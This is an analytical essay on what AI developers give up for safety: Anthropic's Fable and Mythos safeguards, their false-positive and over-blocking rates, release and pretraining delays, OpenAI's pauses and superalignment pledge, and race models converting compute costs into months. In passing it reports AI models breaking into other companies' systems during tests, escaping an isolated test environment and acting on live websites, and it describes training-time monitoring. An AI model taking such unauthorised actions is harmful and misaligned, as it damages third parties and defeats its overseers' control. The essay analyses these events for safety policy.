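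The fallback makes each false alarm less disruptive, since the customer still gets an answer, though from a weaker model. Performance can also suffer on subjects the filters aren't meant to cover. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's own results for the September models included both Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The two models have identical weights, so this is a much cleaner measurement of the performance lost to safeguards than a comparison of separately trained models.

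Anthropic has since narrowed the filters. Fable 5.1 allows customers to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where attackers are more likely to need help. It blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Claude Opus 5, because Anthropic kept a wider margin of safety for the more capable model.

The November version, Fable 5.2, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If nearly all blocks were in these two fields, the figures imply that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If that is right,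 more than half of the earlier blocks added little or no protection.

Making safeguards visible to users can also increase false positives. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards from users, then apologised. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company explains that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly and so release them quickly with few false positives. Visible safeguards are easier to work around, and keeping them robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved.

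US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after their June launch. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the models returned with a new classifier, which blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that had prompted the controls. Anthropic added this classifier in July partly to get its models back on the market, so it is weaker evidence than the June filters of what the company would accept voluntarily.

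### Selling one model at two levels of access

Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Fable, which has the full set of safeguards and is available to anyone, and as Mythos, which has some safeguards removed and is available only to approved organisations. Access was much more limited in April 2026, when the company gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that the programme grew from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in June.

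For those first months, Anthropic had a model well ahead of its other products but could sell it to almost nobody. However, it released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

The continuing cost in lost sales is harder to estimate, because no public figure shows how many customers Anthropic has turned away. Anthropic doesn't recover the loss by charging approved customers more. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists both new models at $8 and $40. Fable 5's safeguards took effect in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the share of revenue lost could be larger, since security firms and drug companies may be heavy users,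 and a customer who is blocked repeatedly may move all of its work elsewhere.

The restriction removes much of what those customers would be paying for. Fable 5.1 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, an older model, and Anthropic reports that the two perform almost identically on such tasks as a result. In one test, Mythos 5.1, the model underlying Fable, exploited known flaws in the Firefox browser in 98% of trials, compared with 52% for Opus 5. Professionals who test their clients' defences have legitimate uses for this ability, but they can't get it from Fable.

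Anthropic has found ways to recover some of these sales. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that, with the 5.1 models, the company still limited Mythos to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. By November, it had expanded the two programmes through which organisations can apply for access. Enterprise customers without approval can also use Mythos 5.2 indirectly through Claude Security, which scans their code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic can therefore charge for the restricted ability while controlling what customers do with it.

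Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its new Mythos-class models for 30 days, including every business customer's, so that it can investigate attacks and false alarms. It has promised not to train on the data, but a company with strict confidentiality rules might still decide not to buy.

Some of these measures serve Anthropic's commercial interests as well as safety. The distillation filter makes it harder for competitors to copy the model. Restricting access can reduce safety in one respect, because defenders outside the programme lack the best tools. Chris Boehm, an executive at the security company Zero Networks, told Help Net Security that a capability available to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle for the industry".

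OpenAI uses filters with a similar structure. Cunningham and colleagues note that its biology safeguards begin with a fast classifier that decides only whether a conversation concerns biology, followed by a more expensive check when necessary. OpenAI also has a specialised security model, GPT-6 Cyber, which can find and exploit flaws, according to a headline in Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. A specialised model gives a developer another way to separate security work from general use, but training and maintaining one would probably cost more than changing the filters on a single model.

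### DALL·E 2 and its less restricted rivals

Restrictions cost developers the most when customers can easily switch to a competitor. Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* gives an example from image generation. OpenAI launched DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. Two competitors, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, launched with fewer safeguards and became more widely used.

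Leike warns that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. For example, people could download Stable Diffusion and run it on their own computers, which would have attracted users even if the safeguards had been identical. To isolate the effect of the safeguards, OpenAI would have had to offer two otherwise identical versions of DALL·E 2 with different safeguards and see which one customers chose.

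The example is still relevant to language models, because Leike considers it particularly easy for customers to switch between models they use through an API (a connection from their own software). DALL·E 2's users had close substitutes within months of its launch. Fable was in a different position in 2026, because a customer whose request fell back to Opus 4.8 still got an answer from a strong model, and Fable was among the best models available for most other work.

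### A cost confined to a few subjects

Anthropic announced in June that Fable's safeguards would frustrate some customers, and it kept the safeguards through two further releases while working to reduce false alarms. This is better evidence that the company will give up some usefulness for safety than a promise about future models would be. The safeguards were already making the product somewhat less useful, and Anthropic could measure the loss in its own benchmarks and could have removed most of it by loosening a threshold.

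But Anthropic accepted this cost in areas where a single case of misuse could be catastrophic, and where the US government had shown that it would intervene. It also designed the safeguards so that most customers would never notice them. In more than 95% of sessions, Fable 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5. An interpretable model with a k of 1.5 would be more expensive or less capable in those sessions too, even for routine tasks such as editing a spreadsheet. The closest Anthropic had come to a cost on all traffic was with its first classifiers, which required 23.7% more compute, and its researchers responded by reducing that to about 1%.

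## The record of delays and research compute given to safety

Anthropic's benchmarks show roughly how much Fable's safeguards lower its scores, but delays are harder to measure. The length of a delay depends on when the company would otherwise have released the model, and usually only the company knows that. Outsiders also can't see how much compute a company gives its safety researchers. The record therefore consists mostly of company statements, although former employees, reporters and legal filings have supported or contradicted some of them.

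### Early delays and shorter tests

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. According to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company decided to use the model for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It launched Claude publicly in March 2023, nearly a year after training it and more than three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

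Anthropic had a working assistant by then, because Bai and colleagues described one with 52 billion parameters in April 2022. Anthropic's reason for holding the model back is harder to confirm, and a young company with no product might have needed some of that year to build one anyway. If the account is accurate, this may still be the most expensive delay on record, since ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot in the meantime.

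OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company said it had spent more than six months making the model safer and better aligned. Some of that work would also have made GPT-4 a better product, as RLHF did for InstructGPT. The wait was also shorter than the dates suggest, because Microsoft had opened its Bing chatbot to some users five weeks before the release, and it confirmed on release day that the chatbot already ran on GPT-4.

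OpenAI later spent much less time on testing. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that the company had compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups had only days to evaluate OpenAI's newest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that they had been given six months, and that some dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing.

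OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient. That is probably true of some tests, and a week of automated testing may cover more than a week of manual work did in 2022. But a fixed set of automated tests could miss the kind of problem that took people two months to find. The reports are good evidence that OpenAI came to accept less delay for safety as competition increased, though they rely largely on unnamed sources.

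OpenAI made an exception for gpt-oss, its open model. In July 2025, about a week before the planned launch, chief executive Sam Altman postponed the release for more safety tests. OpenAI released the model on 5 August, roughly three weeks late. It had more reason than usual to wait, because a developer can't withdraw an open model once people have downloaded it.

### The superalignment pledge

OpenAI made the largest public promise of compute for safety on 5 July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team's goal was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute the company had secured by then.

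If a developer gave safety research 20% of all its compute, it would need 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much compute to do the same amount of other work, which is roughly equivalent to a compute multiplier k of 1.25 on that work. OpenAI promised less, because its 20% applied only to compute secured by July 2023. If the company's total compute grew tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the new total.

The team apparently never received even this smaller amount. In May 2024, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that, according to people familiar with the team, its compute had never come close to 20% and the company had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. It was also unclear whether OpenAI meant to provide the 20% evenly over the four years or leave most of it until the last year.

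Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had already made a similar complaint in public on leaving OpenAI that month, writing that the team had sometimes struggled for compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year into its four-year programme. The company appears never to have published how much compute the team received. The pledge shows what OpenAI thought worth promising in 2023, but these events suggest that the company was unwilling to give up that much compute in practice.

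Better industry-wide figures are scarce. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethics, and estimated that only 1–3% of AI publications were about safety. Publications are a poor guide to company spending, since companies leave much of their work unpublished. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16.

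### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that during a test its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had already stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet. On 7 August, it also slowed the release of its next model, Astra (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

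OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many Astra workloads that didn't yet meet new security standards. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no total.

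OpenAI had committed in advance to something like this slowdown. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company's Preparedness Framework required it to pause development of any model that reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, to work on safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach that level. A promise made before anyone knows what keeping it will require is a useful test of how much a developer will give up for safety. OpenAI kept this one in part, since it let Astra workloads continue if they met the new standards. The company also decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough, and it released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown.

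OpenAI wouldn't say when the slowdown had begun or when the company expected to return to its normal pace, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, a Russian report based on the Guardian's.

OpenAI now monitors its more capable models whenever they use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. Probes check every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute of the monitored inference (running the model, as opposed to adjusting its weights). If, for example, monitored inference took half the compute of a training run, the run would need 10% more compute in total, equivalent to a k of 1.1.

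That overhead is much higher than the roughly 1% that Anthropic's newest classifiers would add to customer traffic, even though both systems begin with probes. It is also unusually relevant to interpretability because OpenAI accepted it to monitor its own models during development. OpenAI could still reduce the overhead, as Anthropic reduced that of its first classifiers.

Another pause followed the one in August. Garattoni reports in *OpenAI decide pausar o desenvolvimento de novas IAs* that OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and use of its most advanced models after one of them escaped from an isolated test environment on 20 September and reached the internet. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September, it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns, according to the list of events in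 KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

These pauses show that a frontier developer will stop valuable work at short notice, but OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. Its models had broken into another company's systems, and a week before the August announcement Senator Bernie Sanders had called on the leading companies to stop. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident. Even so, the company may have had little choice, so the pauses are weaker evidence of what it would give up under less pressure.

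### Anthropic's measures in October and November 2026

Anthropic had taken a different view in August, saying its most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Two months later, Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The company announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension probably makes some tests slower to build or less realistic, but it doesn't directly delay a product.

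Amodei announced the larger measures on 30 November in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the relevant passage. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and says its main purposes are to better secure the model's weights and improve alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Amodei also said that Anthropic would extend it if the company wasn't satisfied with its progress by January.

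Anthropic also announced that it is withholding new frontier models from general release until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Alignment, security and other safety work are exempt from the wait.

The hold on general release should affect revenue most directly, but it has no fixed end date, so its cost is still unknown. That cost also depends heavily on how much better the withheld models are than those already on sale.

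#### What continued

UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes a note to the essay in which Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's smaller-scale research is continuing and will make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 other employees were moving. If the moves are permanent, they could be a larger sacrifice than the delay, because the company gives up those people's work on capabilities for as long as they stay in their new jobs.

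*Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that the models that bring in Anthropic's current revenue still arrived on schedule, with Claude Opus 5.5 released in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

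#### Can anyone confirm the delay?

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company decides when the work is good enough for pretraining to begin. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and be using its compute for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would probably expose such a public claim by the chief executive if it were false.

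Tech Trenches found some evidence of the delay in the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, filed on 26 October. Among the risks to investors, the prospectus mentions a recent decision to postpone pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. Companies can be liable for false statements in a prospectus, so even this critic believes that Anthropic postponed something.

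The filing also makes the motive look more mixed. Stolen weights could be dangerous, but they are also among the company's most valuable property, so a purely commercial developer would want to protect them too. The essay gives alignment and security equal weight, whereas the prospectus, at least as Tech Trenches describes it, mentions only theft. It is impossible to tell how much of the six weeks Anthropic would have accepted for alignment alone.

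Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but this is only weak evidence that investors approved of the six-week delay. A stock index company was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy, and anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay. The rise does suggest that few investors regarded six weeks as a serious loss.

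### How much six weeks slows progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's delay to pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the effect is small because research and development continues. Anthropic has postponed one training run. When the run begins, Anthropic can presumably use whatever its researchers have discovered in the meantime. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

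Two to three days is 5–7% of six weeks, and Amodei wrote that continuing research won't make up for all or nearly all of the delay. These claims seem hard to reconcile, but they may be about different things. Amodei is describing how late Anthropic's next model will be, while Lifland is estimating when AI becomes dangerous. That date depends on a long series of models, so one model can be weeks late and barely change it. Amodei wrote the note before Lifland published the estimate and appears not to have replied since.

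The comparison with interpretability depends on how much time the company loses, which is probably closer to the delay in its next model than to Lifland's two or three days. Six weeks is best treated as an upper estimate of that delay, provided that Anthropic does start in January.

The forecasters expect a larger effect from the 14-day wait, although it sounds like a smaller sacrifice, because it recurs with every new frontier model and its effects accumulate. Lifland estimates that if the wait stayed in force while AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

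In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, delayed it by 126 days. The longer wait is more than four times as long but has only about 3.4 times the effect. During each wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

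All these estimates come from versions of one model of how AI speeds up its own development, and Lifland says the waiting-period figures are highly uncertain. The estimates also assume that the restriction holds. Anthropic itself decides what counts as capabilities research and what counts as exempt safety work, and the two can overlap, since a better method of supervising a model may also make it more useful.

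### What the record leaves out

The table summarises the main entries.

| Period | Developer | What it gave up or promised | Evidence beyond the company's own account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 to March 2023 | Anthropic | Release of the first Claude | None for the motive |
| August 2022 to March 2023 | OpenAI | More than six months before releasing GPT-4 | A tester confirmed six months of evaluation, but Bing used the model early |
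| July 2023 | OpenAI | 20% of the compute it had secured, over four years | Former staff and anonymous sources dispute that the team received it |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of a Mythos model | Limited access from April was public |
| July and August 2026 | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and a larger run put on hold | None for the dates |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Work on its most advanced models and the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Press reports of the incidents that preceded the pauses |
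| October 2026 | Anthropic | Live internet access in internal evaluations | None |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | At least six weeks before pretraining, as planned | An earlier mention in its prospectus |

Nearly every entry began as an announcement by the company that made the sacrifice. The shorter tests and the missing superalignment compute became public through reporters and former employees, because a company has no reason to announce a safety measure it has rejected. Google, for example, disclosed in September 2026 that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. According to KTVU, the disclosure followed an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. Outsiders who looked only at the sacrifices developers announce would overestimate how willing developers are to make sacrifices for safety.

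Some sacrifices may go unannounced. Before its listing, Anthropic mentioned the pretraining delay to investors as a risk and did not publicise it as an achievement. Amodei waited until October to write on X that holding back Mythos from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", though selected cyber defenders had access to the model from April. In the November essay, Amodei claims more generally that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does this, but not always, and adds that circumstances have sometimes left it little choice.

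The record is also almost entirely about two companies. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear to have announced no comparable delays to training, even though Meta's Muse model also broke into another company's systems during a test. PYMNTS contrasted OpenAI with Meta in an article headlined *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the usual safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it. What the most cautious developers have accepted is therefore a poor guide to what all their competitors would accept.

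Delays can have commercial or technical causes too. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but by November Amodei said only that it would arrive at some point. The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* links the delay to disappointing progress across the industry, not to safety. In May 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed its largest Llama 4 model because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. If either company had cited safety instead, outsiders would have had difficulty disproving it.

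A developer short of chips can also lose less from a training pause than the length of the pause suggests, because it can use some of the idle chips to serve paying customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Altman discussed a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival companies. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because demand for Astra was straining its compute.

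## How large a cost competition would tolerate

Delays and the extra compute that interpretable models need both leave a developer behind its rivals. The extra compute can be expressed as a delay, because training methods improve every year. A developer that needs more compute than others could wait until better methods made up the difference, and the length of that wait can be compared with other delays.

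### Converting compute into months

Suppose that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. After t years, it has fallen by a factor of g^t. A developer with a fixed compute budget and a compute multiplier of k reaches today's best capability once g^t = k, which takes

t = ln k / ln g years.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that g is about 6. The table also gives the wait at g = 3, which is well within the paper's range of uncertainty.

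| Compute multiplier k | Wait at g = 6 | Wait at g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 8 days | 13 days |
| 1.1 | 19 days | 32 days |
| 1.5 | 2.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 4.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 8 | 14 months | 23 months |
| 14 | 18 months | 29 months |
| 100 | 31 months | 50 months |
| 1,000 | 46 months | 75 months |

Anthropic's six-week delay is equivalent to a k of about 1.23 at g = 6, or 1.13 at g = 3. The extra arithmetic in Steerling-8B's concept layer (k of about 1.04) is equivalent to a delay of roughly a week. Even at g = 6, OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, which need 100 to 1,000 times the compute, would put a developer two and a half to four years behind, and ChatGPT has existed for only four years.

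### How fast training methods improve

These waits depend heavily on g, which nobody can measure directly. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models. They assume that a model's score depends on its training compute and the quality of its algorithms:

capability = m × ln(compute) + b

The slope m, measured within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, averaged 0.168. Each family was trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among the most capable models, the algorithm term b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

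The slope is the least reliable part of this estimate. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a g of 4, LLaMA 3.1 gives 20, and the full range is 1 to 50. Waiting would make up a k of 2 in two months if g were 50, but would never help if g were 1, because methods would not be improving. A LessWrong post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a higher figure still, but a commenter objected that a few unusually inefficient models, such as Grok 3, account for most of the result.

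Ho and colleagues also assume that methods improve equally fast at every scale, which they lacked the data to test. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture of experts saves 10% of the compute at 10^20 FLOPs but 75% at 10^25. If many improvements work this way, g is higher for frontier developers than for small laboratories. The conversion then needs values of both g and k at frontier scale, but researchers have measured k only on much smaller models.

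Progress may also be speeding up. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, but the interval is wide, about 1.3 to 3 times, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If training efficiency were also improving twice as fast, g would rise from 6 to 36 and every wait in the table would be half as long. A k of 2 would then take 2.3 months to make up. A rival's lead in months would shrink at the same rate, so the shorter waits would help less than they appear to.

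### What frontier training runs use

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOPs to train, and many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A reader replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still have used more, because Kaplan's statement covered only "most" of the models.

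Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate this compute, and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). This supports using g as the basis of the conversion. It also suggests that a developer could make up for a modest k by buying more compute instead of waiting. At 40% of peak speed, 100,000 H100 chips would take about a month to perform 10^26 operations. They would need another two weeks if k were 1.5, and eight years in total if it were 100.

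Kaplan's figures also show why pretraining loss can be a misleading measure of the penalty. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and its reasoning model o3 had a loss of 0.902, about 3% higher. For an interpretable model, that gap converts to a k of roughly 1.6 to 2. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index, while GPT-4.5 scored 137. Reinforcement learning had more than made up for the weaker pretraining. Rivals can use reinforcement learning too, so an interpretable model would still be at a disadvantage if everything else were equal. But a developer that was better at the later stages of training could compete with a worse pretrained model.

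### Where the conversion breaks down

A developer can catch up after a one-time delay, but a constant multiplier keeps it the same number of months behind with every new model. If the interpretable design has a worse scaling exponent, the gap widens as training compute grows. In the earlier example, where k rises from 1.5 at 10^20 FLOPs to 5.27 at 10^26, the gap at g = 6 grows from less than three months to eleven.

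A multiplier of k also raises the cost of every query by a factor of the square root of k, if the developer keeps to 20 training tokens per parameter. A k of 2 adds about 41%, and a k of 100 makes each query ten times as expensive. A delay alone does not make a model more expensive to run.

The formula overstates how much a delay sets a company back, because research continues during the delay. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that a six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If that is right, the equivalent k is about 1.01, not 1.23. For an interpretable design, the formula could instead understate the setback. If a company had to test its new ideas on interpretable models, each experiment would take k times the compute, and the company would find fewer improvements. It could avoid this by experimenting on dense models, but some of the improvements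 might not carry over to interpretable ones.

### How much of a lead would be used up

Suppose a developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival and g is 6. An interpretable design with a k of 1.5 would use up 2.7 months of that lead and leave the developer about nine days ahead. With a k of 2, the developer would fall more than six weeks behind. The largest k it could accept without falling behind is 6^(3/12), or about 1.57. If g were 3, the limit would be 1.32.

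Three months is a reasonable figure for the gap between the leading US companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart. Their lead over Chinese developers is longer, at about seven months according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, cited in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* If every US developer adopted the same interpretable design, that lead would cover a k of about 2.8 at g = 6, or 1.9 at g = 3.

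ChinaTalk also provides a check on the conversion. It cites a calculation by IFP, a think tank, that the top US companies' 16-fold advantage in compute should by itself produce a lead of about 13 months. That is 3.25 months for each doubling, compared with 4.6 months at g = 6. The IFP figure could be shorter because developers add hardware each year as well as improving their methods. At 3.25 months per doubling, a seven-month lead would cover a k of about 4.5.

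The article argues that slowing AI development in the US would also slow it somewhat in China. IFP estimates that Chinese developers recover about six and a half months by training on the outputs of US models, and they would have less to copy if those models came out later. The US might therefore keep its lead at a higher k than the arithmetic gives.

A lead is useful for this purpose only if its holder is willing to give some of it up. Amodei has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and Qian inferred from US policy that the implicit answer was "the larger, the better". If policymakers think this way, even a large lead would leave little room for a k of 2.

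### What formal models of a race predict

The example above assumes that the leader gives up exactly its whole lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much a leader would choose to give up. In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI is safe with probability s. A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI. Here e is the enmity between teams, and at e = 1 losing to a team that builds a safe AI is as bad as a disaster.

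Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just under s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team stops competing when the two are equal, which happens at

s = Δ/e.

At maximum enmity, the leader can give up capability equal to its lead for the sake of safety. At e = 0.5, it can give up twice as much, because the second team would rather lose to a fairly safe rival than win recklessly. If capability is measured in months, a leader three months ahead could then spend six months on safety work. At g = 6, that raises the largest tolerable k from 1.57 to about 2.4.

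Armstrong and colleagues found that a race usually becomes more dangerous with more teams and with more information about the teams' capabilities. With two teams, μ = 1 and maximum enmity, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's capability and 67% if everybody knows every team's. With five teams, the figures are 80% and 83%. Publishing loss curves and assessments like METR's could therefore make the race more dangerous, though the model is very simple. It has only one winner, and any team can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate.

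Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use a less abrupt contest. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s):

p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance and s is the odds of avoiding a disaster. A, B, α and β describe how effectively compute produces each. The safety tax is θ, and a value above zero means that more capable systems are harder to make safe. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, so a slightly weaker developer still has a good chance.

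This greatly affects how much using an interpretable model would reduce a developer's chance of winning. Suppose two developers spend the same amount on performance, but one uses a design with a multiplier of k. That developer's chance of winning is 1/(1 + k^β). At β = 0.5, a value Jensen and colleagues use for illustration, the chance is 49% when k is 1.1, 41% when k is 2 and 9% when k is 100. Under the rules of *Racing to the Precipice*, a developer with the same 10% penalty would always lose an otherwise even race.

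Jensen and colleagues solved their model numerically for many sets of values, so their results are observed patterns, not proofs. One is that when developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is below α/β. When a developer multiplies both kinds of spending by ten, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 10^(α − θβ). With α and β at 0.5, the odds rise by 78% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 44% if θ is 1.5. An interpretable design with a worse scaling exponent would be more like the second case, and a developer could not count on falling compute prices to make it affordable.

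Another result is that a large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk of disaster arbitrarily small, because its competitors can no longer keep up and it can focus on safety. But a modest subsidy to a developer that is only somewhat more careful than its rival often increases the risk, since the rival may cut corners to stay in the race. A small lead held by a careful company may therefore improve safety less than its size suggests.

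Jensen and colleagues summarise related models by Trager and co-authors, who disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information about capabilities. Trager and co-authors find that revealing capabilities usually reduces risk, except in a highly rivalrous race where cutting corners almost guarantees victory. They also find that a leader with a clear advantage has reason to share some technology with a competitor that agrees to leave the race. Both results depend on the assumed reward for winning, and nobody has fitted any of these models to data from AI companies.

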